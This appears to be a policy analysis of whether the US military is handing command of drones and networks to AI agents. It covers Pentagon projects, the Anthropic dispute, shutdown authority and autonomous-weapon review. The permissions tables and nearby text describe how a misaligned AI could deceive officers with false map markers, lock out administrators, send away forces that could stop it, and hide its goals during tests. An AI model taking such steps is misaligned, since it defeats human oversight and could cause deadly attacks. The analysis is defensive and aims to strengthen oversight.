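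The number of drones a military uses would be poor evidence about who will command them, because a person could approve every strike even in a very large attack. The usual argument for a connection is that people can't keep up. Each drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, so an attack with 1,000 drones in an hour would need 3,000 to 6,000 of them. Software would have to do most of that work, but approving strikes is a small part of it. If software flew the drones, watched the sensors and matched drones to targets, 100 officers could each approve ten strikes in that hour, with six minutes for each one. A military could therefore cut its drone crews by 97% and still have a person decide on every target. It might still let software decide for other reasons, such as jamming or haste.

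Bulk drone purchases are weak evidence that a military plans to let software agents command weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of militaries with such plans buy drones in bulk, as do 70% of those without them. Learning that a military buys drones in bulk would then raise the estimated probability that it has such plans from 10% to only 12.5%.

The DAWG's use of orchestration software would be more informative, but less of it is public. The official acting as Pentagon comptroller said the group's staff were with companies "testing different systems and orchestration tools for autonomy," according to Breaking Defense (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) describes officials as "tight-lipped" about the group's progress and functions. The group's director, Major General Steven Marks, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March that the operators testing these systems would eventually develop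 the doctrine for using them. If so, the rules on what an operator must approve could take shape during testing, with company engineers present, well before a headquarters publishes anything.

At the same hearing, Senator Jack Reed asked how the Pentagon would keep command and control over large numbers of autonomous systems. Metz, who had 28 seconds left to answer, said that operators were "on the loop on this 100 percent of the time." Taken literally, that means operators supervise the weapons and can intervene, which is less control than being "in the loop" and approving each strike. Metz probably didn't mean it literally, since pilots still fly most of the small drones his program was buying, but the distinction would matter a great deal in a written policy.

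### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots. A four-star officer will lead the command, which will have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of these systems, and the target date for establishing it is October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

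*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of November 30 set out the next steps. The Pentagon was to send instructions to the forces by December 4, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the year and nominate a commander by January 7. A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without it, so the project could go ahead in some form even if Congress did nothing.

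Despite the command's name, its approved mission is mainly about supply. The command is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems and deliver "persistent combat power." The mission statement does not specify who or what will choose targets. The command could carry out this mission by assigning a trained operator to every drone or by buying software that makes operators unnecessary.

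Under the plan, Hegseth is creating new job categories and career paths for drone specialists in every service, which suggests that people will stay involved. An army that expected agents to run its drones would have less reason to do this. Having thousands of people who can fly drones by hand would also make an agent much easier to switch off. But the same career paths could train people to supervise agents instead, and a supervisor who has never flown a drone couldn't take over from an agent.

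The new command could also gather scattered drone programs under shared software. The Senate committee's draft defense bill proposes its own robotics command, whose duties include "interoperability, doctrine development, and operational employment," according to Liang. Interoperability is an ordinary and sensible military goal, but it would also let one agent reach the weapons of every service, so the command's first software standards deserve more attention than its budget.

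### The projects in Hegseth's AI memorandum

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 is the clearest evidence that the Pentagon wants agents in this role. Hegseth's memorandum set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects," two of which concern agents or swarms in combat. It also gave a new board power to waive some internal requirements.

Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." When the Pentagon launched the project in June, it described agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and recommend options to commanders within seconds. Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets," according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. This is much more modest than "kill chain execution,"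 which, read literally, would include sending weapons at targets.

The June wording deserves more weight because it is more specific and describes an actual product. But it comes from a press release and applies to the version launched in June. The January phrase shows how much further officials could later go under the project's mandate.

Oversight of the agents may already be a problem. An intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices were starting to use agents and that people could build their own. The official called tracking each agent's performance a major challenge, and *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) adds that governing all of them will be "nearly impossible." Most of these agents presumably do office work, but an agency that couldn't list its agents would struggle to identify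 which of them could reach a weapon.

For Swarm Forge, a project focused on the weapons themselves, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) asked companies in March to demonstrate at least four drones from more than one vendor working together. CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) calls for "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions such as "Find, Fix, Finish," where "Finish" means destroying the target. It also promises "meaningful human command" but does not define the phrase.

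DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) describes other requirements in the solicitation: AI agents that assign roles among the drones, "minimal operator intervention", and control spread across the swarm so that losing one drone doesn't stop the rest. Spreading control makes the swarm harder for an enemy to disable, and might make it harder for its owners to disable too. The office also wanted software that could adjust its own confidence thresholds during a mission. If the software lowered its threshold, the swarm would attack things it had previously identified with too little confidence, without a new order.

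These are the features of the fourth kind of software, but for only a handful of drones. The Pentagon was asking for something it admitted it lacked. According to the solicitation, the United States also has no doctrine for using such systems in large numbers. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports on the companies chosen for the June trials.

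An earlier Swarm Forge test shows why demonstrations are hard to interpret. On January 8, one leader drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit." But Auterion, which supplied the software, told reporters that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). If Auterion is right, this was target-group approval followed by automatic coordination, and anyone who had seen only the video would have misclassified it.

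### Voice commands and general-purpose models

A related contest brings general-purpose models close to a fleet's controls. In January the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, joined the DAWG and the Navy in offering $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator." The software is meant to turn a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for a whole fleet of vehicles from any manufacturer, according to *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). SpaceX and its AI company xAI entered the contest, according to DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026).

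OpenAI joined the US drone swarm trial through two defense companies. Its technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or have targeting authority, according to two people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026).

Whether translation is a minor job depends on the orders. One sample order in the contest guidance tells a group of vehicles to take up a particular formation, which leaves little to interpret. Another tells them to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo," according to Breaking Defense. That order doesn't define a threat or specify what to do when one crosses. Unless a person has specified both beforehand, software has to decide. The DAWG's then director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wanted commanders to express "desired effects,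 constraints, timing, and priorities." An order that gives only a desired effect is a goal, and software that turns it into tasks for 50 drones is acting as an agent, even if its makers call it a translator.

The guidance also requires the orchestrator to keep working when jamming cuts it off from people, and says it may eventually have to run with no outside connection. It sensibly prohibits the system from giving operators "false assumptions of control." A screen that showed 50 drones as under control when 20 had been out of contact for an hour would mislead operators in this way.

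The projects are better evidence than the money. They show that the Pentagon is seeking software that plans and assigns tasks with little human involvement, and that companies are building prototypes. They don't show that anyone has given a general-purpose agent standing authority over many weapons. The memorandum is a reason to keep checking, because in it Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." He didn't define "alignment" and may have meant agreement among offices more than the goals of AI systems, but either way he was asking for speed at the expense of caution.

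### Documents that would settle it

An army in which people approve every strike could have the same drones, budget and command as one in which they approve almost none, though some routine paperwork would show the difference.

| Document | Would suggest close human control | Would suggest an agent in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Interface specification: the messages that software can send to a drone | Drones reject any strike order without a named officer's signature | The software can issue a valid strike order by itself |
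| Settings and user permissions | Only a senior commander can turn approval off, and it comes back on after a set time | Any operator can turn it off for the whole fleet, with no time limit |
| Test plan | Testers check that drones stop on command and behave safely when they lose contact | Testers score only targets hit and the operator's workload |
| Doctrine for swarms | It lists which tasks need approval, including moves as well as strikes | It tells commanders to set goals and leave the tasks to software |
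| Staffing tables | Enough approvers for the expected pace, and enough pilots to work without the agent | One supervisor for hundreds of drones |
| Records of past orders | A person's decision next to each strike | Strikes that trace back only to a goal someone set days earlier |

The interface specification would be the most useful document for judging what an agent could do, because it describes which commands the drones will accept rather than what anyone has promised. Even with a strict specification, officers might sign whatever appears on their screens, and only the staffing tables and the records of orders would reveal that. The test plan for the orchestrator contest may be the easiest to obtain, since companies have to know how the Pentagon will score them.

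The Senate committee's draft would make some of this paperwork compulsory. According to Liang, the systems it covers would need a way for people to intervene or shut them down, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also set up a central database of failures and near misses. It would not require a person to approve each strike, so an agent could control a fleet and still comply. But people could much more easily catch an agent pursuing some other goal if it kept accurate records of why it chose each target and could not edit them.

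## AI access to military command networks

An AI agent can direct weapons only if a network carries its orders to them. Armed forces send orders, targeting data and status reports over command networks. The third sign is a general-purpose AI with standing permission to send orders on such a network, or to change the network's software or other users' access. Read-only access is a much weaker sign, though officials tend to announce both kinds of access as "deployment."

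### Five levels of permission

Suppose a brigade uses 40 drones to guard a bridge and connects an AI to its command network. The danger depends largely on what the AI's account allows it to do.

| Permission | What the AI can do for the brigade | What a misaligned AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Summarize drone reports and look up where units are | Learn who could shut it down, and when they are busy |
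| Write to shared pictures and plans | Add, relabel or delete markers on the map everyone uses | Hide a unit, or make a friendly one look hostile |
| Send messages or orders | Tell drone 14 to attack a tank, or a company to move | Send away the forces that could stop it |
| Change software or other users' permissions | Update the drones' software, open and close accounts | Give itself more access and lock out the administrators |
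| Act across several networks | Do any of these things on the army's, air force's and supply networks | Interfere with forces that would otherwise be free to respond |

An AI that can only read can act only by influencing what people believe. An AI that can also edit the shared map could relabel a friendly company as hostile. An officer might then order an attack on that company in good faith, and a second officer who checked the order against the same map would see nothing wrong. This risk is easy to underestimate because the AI still gives no orders. Engineers can reduce it by logging every change and showing the AI's entries in a different color.

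Once an AI can send orders, it no longer has to mislead an officer into sending them. Soldiers might still question a strange order, but drones would not.

The most serious permission on any one network is the ability to change users' access, because whoever has it can use it to get all the others. An AI that can edit accounts can give itself the right to send orders and close the accounts of the people who would shut it down. Security engineers usually guard against such abuse by human administrators by limiting each account to what the job requires and having two people approve sensitive changes. The same precautions would work on an AI, as long as it does not control both of the accounts used for approval.

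Access to several networks can accompany any of the other permissions. An AI with read-only access to five networks is probably less dangerous than one that administers a single network. But an AI that could send orders on most of a country's military networks could interfere with most of the forces that country's government would use against it.

Recent models are also good enough at hacking that they could gain more access than their permissions allow. This worry is one reason for the secret safety measures that Tucker (2026) describes in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

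### Two meanings of "deployed"

When an officer types a question into a chatbot on a classified network, the model writes an answer, and nothing else happens until the officer uses it. The model needs no authority on the command network.

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to send drone 14 to certain coordinates. A program around the model turns the request into a command, attaches a credential (a password or digital key proving the sender may give such commands) and sends it. The result goes back to the model, which writes the next request. The network checks the credential, so the agent's commands look the same as an officer's unless engineers have labeled them.

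The same model on the same server can do both jobs. Only the surrounding program and the credential differ, and a press release about the model may not mention either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit brought by the AI company Anthropic, lists the same distinction among the undisputed facts. With access to tools, Anthropic's model Claude can carry out tasks without ongoing direction from a user. The risk that a model's behavior diverges from its trainers' goals is greater when it acts this way with little supervision.

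GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for using commercial AI models in unclassified work, shows how little can be inferred from "deployment". More than 1.3 million Pentagon employees had used it by the time of the classified agreements described below, according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies*. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was added after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

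Less than two weeks later, an official described the portal's limits in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). "I can't build agents," the official said, adding that GenAI.mil had no API (a connection that lets other programs use a model) and could not work inside an email inbox. For that official, at least, one of the largest AI deployments in any government worked only as a chatbot. But a photo caption in the same article says the GenAI.mil task force taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July. Perhaps different users have different tools, or the official meant something more capable than the agents in the class. Either way, one can't tell from the number of users how many agents there are or what they are allowed to do.

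It also matters whose credential an agent uses. If it uses an officer's account, the logs will attribute its actions to the officer, and administrators can't cut off the agent without cutting off the officer too. If the agent has its own identity, they can restrict it, trace what it did and revoke its access in one step. It would be reassuring to see a rule requiring separate identities for agents, and worrying to see one that lets agents inherit all of their users' permissions.

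### Agreements for classified networks

In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use." The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some already had contracts while others were still working out the details. So outsiders learned of at least part of the deployment before it happened.

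The announcement described the networks by "impact level," the Pentagon's scale for how sensitive the data on a system may be. Impact Level 6 covers data up to Secret. Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term, but NTD found a notice from the Defense Information Systems Agency that defines it as Top Secret.

An impact level indicates how sensitive a system's data is, not how much authority the AI has. A model that summarizes Top Secret reports for analysts may have permission only to read, while an agent that sends orders to supply trucks over an unclassified network has more power to act. The term "operational use" doesn't specify the AI's authority either, since it could mean translating intercepted messages or directing a battle.

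Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters in September that users of the Maven targeting software had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, according to Vincent. The military is therefore using general-purpose models from more than one company close to targeting decisions. This falls short of the sign, because Maven's known role is to recommend targets and weapons to people.

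Contracts might specify permissions more exactly, but they are hard to get. The Intercept had to sue to get the records about the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that Biddle (2026) reports on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Even a full contract may leave out an agent's permissions, since each network's administrators can set those later.

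### Rules for AI on these networks

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, which also orders a revision of Directive 3000.09, directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay." It gives agencies 120 days, until early October, to speed up their procurement of models from several vendors. Both provisions increase the number of people who can use a model, but neither gives a model permission to send orders.

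A less prominent provision is more relevant to this sign. It required agencies to start, by the same deadline, "joint AI data and model exchanges" that users can reach from multiple enclaves (separately secured parts of a network). The memorandum doesn't explain how these exchanges would work. They could be libraries from which each enclave copies a model, with no live connection between the copies, or shared services that receive requests from many enclaves and send back results.

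A library is safer than a shared service because it keeps networks more separate, and that separation is one of the better protections against a takeover. With a library, a misaligned copy in one enclave could not easily send instructions to a copy in another, though identical copies might behave alike without communicating. A shared service would put one running system in contact with many enclaves, which might let it coordinate among them. The word "exchanges" could describe either design.

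The memorandum also requires all AI that these agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take "corrective action" when needed. This is a sensible start, but the definition sets no time limit, and "corrective action" could mean anything from cutting the power to requesting a software fix. An agent that took two minutes to redirect a fleet could count as controllable even if its supervisors needed 35 minutes to stop it.

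The memorandum also requires "steerability," which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This definition is closer to the problem of misalignment than the previous one. Researchers can't yet reliably verify steerability in advanced models, so the requirement is partly an aspiration. The memorandum at least acknowledges this gap by telling agencies to prioritize research on steerability.

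NSPM-11 doesn't mention AI agents or how to identify them, but it orders several documents that could. These include a policy on governing AI in national security systems, due in early September, and baseline security practices, due a month later. The memorandum also orders a classified annex. It is unclear whether any of these now limits what an agent's account may do.

A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) set out who is responsible for the security of these systems in general. It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for identity and key management services, and for testing the products that pass data between networks of different classifications. An AI working across such networks by approved means would have to go through those products, which gives officials an obvious place to restrict it. Agencies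 must also keep an inventory of their national security systems. The inventory would help more if it listed each agent and its permissions, but the memorandum requires only a count of systems at minimum.

The clearest public rule, in a Pentagon instruction in force since September 8, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated software change to functions critical for security or safety (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Developers must treat the AI's code as "unverified input," test it as they would test code written by hand, and record which models and versions they used.

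This rule is a real safeguard because software that controls permissions is presumably critical for security. But an agent that already had an administrator's account could change users' permissions without writing any code, so the rule might not apply. Approval could also become nominal if the AI wrote more code than the reviewers could read. A reviewer with eight hours has over a minute per line to check 400 lines, but only about a second per line to check 30,000.

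The Pentagon plans to use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information, in a pilot program announced in October (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The pilot is a response to slow, outdated procedures, a real problem unrelated to command. But it could give AI a narrow form of control over access, because classification labels help determine who may read a document. An AI that only suggested labels would pose little danger, but one that applied them by itself could keep a warning about its own behavior from the people who needed to read it. Permission to apply labels therefore deserves more scrutiny than clerical work usually gets.

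### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic became a public fight about who controls military AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

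Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

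Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Its concern about surveillance was that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main concern was who makes the decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said the company's leaders had suggested in a December meeting that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to its limits. If that account is accurate, a commander would understandably object. Michael also warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argues in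 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that, even without sabotage, a supplier creates uncertainty in operations simply by reserving control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

The evidence in court went against the Pentagon on whether Anthropic could control its models remotely. Neither side disputed that once the military had deployed a model, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. A deployed model stays fixed until someone replaces it with a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions, which existed only in the contract. The Pentagon eventually backed away from the claim that the company had a back door.

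Two courts, applying different laws, have reached opposite results. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though it said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

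The courts' factual findings conflict less than their rulings, because a company that cannot change a deployed model could still build unwanted limits into the next one. The courts disagree on whether the Pentagon had good reason to expect that from Anthropic. The California judge found nothing to support that expectation, and noted that on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The appeals court gave more weight to the secretary's responsibility for judging the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

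On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

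The Pentagon could have rejected Anthropic's terms because it plans to let AI kill without human approval, or simply because it objects to a supplier setting any terms, so the dispute does not prove that it has such plans. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. If the order holds, contracts for autonomous attack and for office work will contain the same phrase, and outsiders will lose one way they might have noticed a restriction being dropped.

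The removal of Claude is better evidence on whether the military can withdraw an AI system. Vincent reports that by September 10, over six months after the president's order, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. So the military can replace a supplier in months, though not in days without disruption. It hasn't shown that it could do the same work without any such model, as it would need to if officials came to distrust them all.

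### Who can switch a model off

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum issued during this dispute, is meant to settle the general question. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

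The case for the rule is strong. Voters can't remove a chief executive who switches off an army's software during a war, and the executive might do it for money or under pressure from a foreign government. A remote switch is also a safety risk, because a hacker or a misaligned AI working inside the company could use it to get into the system. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States depends on AI that it "cannot easily walk away from." That dependence gives the government good reason to prevent suppliers from cutting off its access.

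Without a remote switch, there is one fewer way to stop a dangerous model. A company studies its own models more closely than any customer does, and it can see how commercial versions behave. Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI discovered that a model already running on military networks had been hiding its goals during tests. The company could shut the model down that day if it had a remote switch. Otherwise it would have to convince officials, who might suspect it of trying to regain its veto and might be using the same model to assess the warning.

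The rule's effect depends on where the model runs. Anthropic already had no outside switch on the military systems described in the California case. Software on those systems records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't intervene. The rule would matter more for models that a company runs on its own computers. It also makes it unlikely that anyone will build an outside switch for classified systems.

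The government itself could presumably order an AI disconnected. Under NSPM-12, the director of the NSA can issue an emergency directive requiring an agency to take "any lawful action" on a national security system that faces a substantial threat to its information security. But the directive goes to the head of the agency through its information officers, who then have to carry it out. This could take hours, and it works only if someone inside notices the problem and the messages don't travel over a network the AI can alter.

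The rule allows a compromise. Companies would have no veto, but contracts could require them to report signs of misalignment immediately to a named official who has the authority and a separate physical means to shut the model down.

### How visible each permission is

| Permission | What outsiders can see | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Press releases, numbers of users, some contracts | High |
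| Write to shared pictures and plans | Product demonstrations, training courses, accounts from users | Moderate |
| Send messages or orders | Interface specifications and test plans, if someone obtains them; otherwise leaks and accident reports | Low |
| Change software or other users' permissions | Some general rules, such as the September instruction on AI-written code | Moderate for the rules, very low for actual accounts |
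| Act across several networks | Orders to build shared systems, but rarely approvals for particular connections | Low |

The most visible permission is also the least dangerous. Armed forces and AI companies like to announce that a model is available to a million people, but have little reason to publish a list of the accounts that can send orders. An administrator can also change an account's permissions in minutes, without a new contract or budget request.

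The absence of public reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. If this sign were as common as the one in the earlier worked example, and outsiders would find out about it only one time in ten, an observer who started with an estimate of 10% and saw nothing should lower it only to about 9.6%.

Much of what is public about the controls on Claude came out because Anthropic sued the government and a judge published the undisputed facts. Outsiders can't count on another such lawsuit, and few suppliers would want to repeat Anthropic's experience. A more dependable source would be a published rule on which permissions an AI agent may hold and who must approve each one. The Pentagon has already published rules of this kind for AI-written code, and it could do the same for agents without revealing anything about a particular network.

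## Waiving or rewriting the review of autonomous weapons

A military can weaken its control over autonomous weapons before they reach any unit by skipping or weakening the process for deciding whether to build and field them. In the United States, that process is the senior review. The fourth sign is a decision to waive the review or to change the rules so that fewer weapons need it. Congress has passed a law to track waivers, but they are probably the least worrying way to avoid the review.

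### Two approvals, three officials each time

Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense reviews an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three senior officials have to agree each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official in the first review is the under secretary for research and engineering, and in the second it is the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining weapons.

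Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds.

1. The Army works out whether the drone needs the review. It can ask a working group of officials from the department's policy, legal, AI, testing and other offices.
2. If the drone does need it, the Army sends a request to the under secretary for policy.
3. Before formal development, the three officials check the design. It must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keep attacks within the time and area the commander intended. There must also be test plans and a preliminary legal review.
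4. Engineers build the drone, and testers try it under realistic conditions.
5. Before fielding, the three officials check the results. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves. The Army must have a way to monitor changes that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished their review.
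6. If the Army later changes the drone's algorithms, targets or mission so much that it no longer matches what the officials approved, the process starts again.

The first approval comes fairly late. Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and reviewed a preliminary design, so the Army may already have flown prototypes by then. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, but putting a prototype into operational use does.

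Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks, if they fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and unmanned vessels, again only against materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would presumably include some jammers

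The Congressional Research Service describes the review as also covering some semi-autonomous weapons. Under the directive, the review covers a semi-autonomous weapon only if it can also operate autonomously.

The defensive exemptions exist for good reason, but they cover both a gun on a ship and "networked defense," in which the weapon may be far from the base it protects. Interceptors around dozens of bases could all be exempt, even if one program controlled them. The exemption requires a supervising operator and limits the weapons to local defense, but no senior official has to consider the network as a whole.

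### What the reviewers look for

The Pentagon designed the review mainly to prevent attacks on unintended targets, but some of its requirements would also help against a misaligned AI. The limits on time and area make it harder to give a system standing authority, and the procedures for switching functions off would help people stop a weapon in time. Testers also have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior," which is the closest the directive comes to requiring a test for whether a system might pursue its own goals.

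The directive does not require the officials to consider how many weapons one AI could command, or how hard it would be to stop using that AI. They review one weapon system at a time, so 30 types of drone could pass 30 reviews even if the same software controlled all of them. That software might never need a review if the department decided it was not a weapon system. So the agent that best fits the five conditions for takeover-relevant delegation could go into service without a review or a waiver.

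Even so, the review lets three senior people from outside the service that wants the weapon ask awkward questions and say no.

### "Urgent military need"

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, to waive them in cases of "urgent military need." The directive doesn't define that phrase or limit how long a waiver can last. These officials can therefore ask to skip their own review, but a general or a drone company that wants a waiver has to persuade one of them to request it.

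A waiver removes only the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The directive's separate requirements for realistic testing and a legal review would still apply, so a drone covered by a waiver should still have passed both. But the department would lose the independent check that this work was done well.

Some waivers would be reasonable. Suppose an enemy starts jamming the radio links to American drones, and the Army has an autonomous version that has passed its tests but is three months from approval. Waiving the review for that drone, in that war, for six months would save soldiers' lives at little risk of takeover. The waiver would be more worrying if the Army renewed it after the war or used it to justify skipping the next drone's review.

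### From zero to no comment

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes this statement and contrasts it with what officials were willing to say in 2023.

The United States already had autonomous weapons at the time of the 2019 statement. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, said in 2023 that the military had been integrating such systems "for decades," and gave Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns as examples. Both are mainly defensive, and the current directive exempts supervised defense of that kind from review. The statement probably meant that every weapon with some autonomy had fit an exemption, but an observer who heard "no reviews" might have concluded that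 the military had no such weapons.

After the Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, officials stopped answering questions about the review. At a conference that August, a senior official working on autonomy said, "We have started that process," but added that the details were classified. In September, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review "with regard to any particular weapon system," and had nothing to add when asked whether any system had been through it.

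The change from "none" to "no comment," together with that remark, suggests that the first reviews began between 2019 and 2023, though the official may have meant preliminary discussions. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them.

The Pentagon could probably release the number of weapons reviewed without naming them, as it did in 2019, when the number was zero. It has good reason to keep the names secret, since an enemy could start working on countermeasures. But learning, for example, that officials had reviewed nine weapons and approved seven would not help an enemy much.

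### What Congress has to learn

A 2025 law, now section 130g of title 10 of the US Code, requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. Each notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary can put some of its contents in a classified annex. The law also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09.

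The notice can come 30 days after the decision. In that time, US forces would hit about 10,000 targets at the average pace of the first 38 days of the campaign against Iran. Because the notice is unclassified, a member of Congress can discuss it more easily, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the public might learn of a waiver months later or never.

Two older laws cover some of what the waiver law leaves out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense act for fiscal year 2024 requires notice within 30 days of any change to the directive, with a description of the change and the reasons for it. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2025 waiver law requires that report to cover legal reviews as well.

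| What the Pentagon does | What it must tell Congress |
|---|---|
| Waives the review for a weapon | Reasons, description and expected duration, within 30 days |
| Changes the directive | Description and reasons, within 30 days |
| Approves or deploys a lethal autonomous weapon | An annual report, through 2029 |
| Decides that a weapon fits an exemption | No specific notice, but officials should record the decision internally |
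| Classes a weapon as semi-autonomous | No specific notice, but officials should record the decision internally |
| Decides that a software update is too small to need a new review | No specific notice |
| Issues new guidance on how to apply the directive | Apparently no specific notice |

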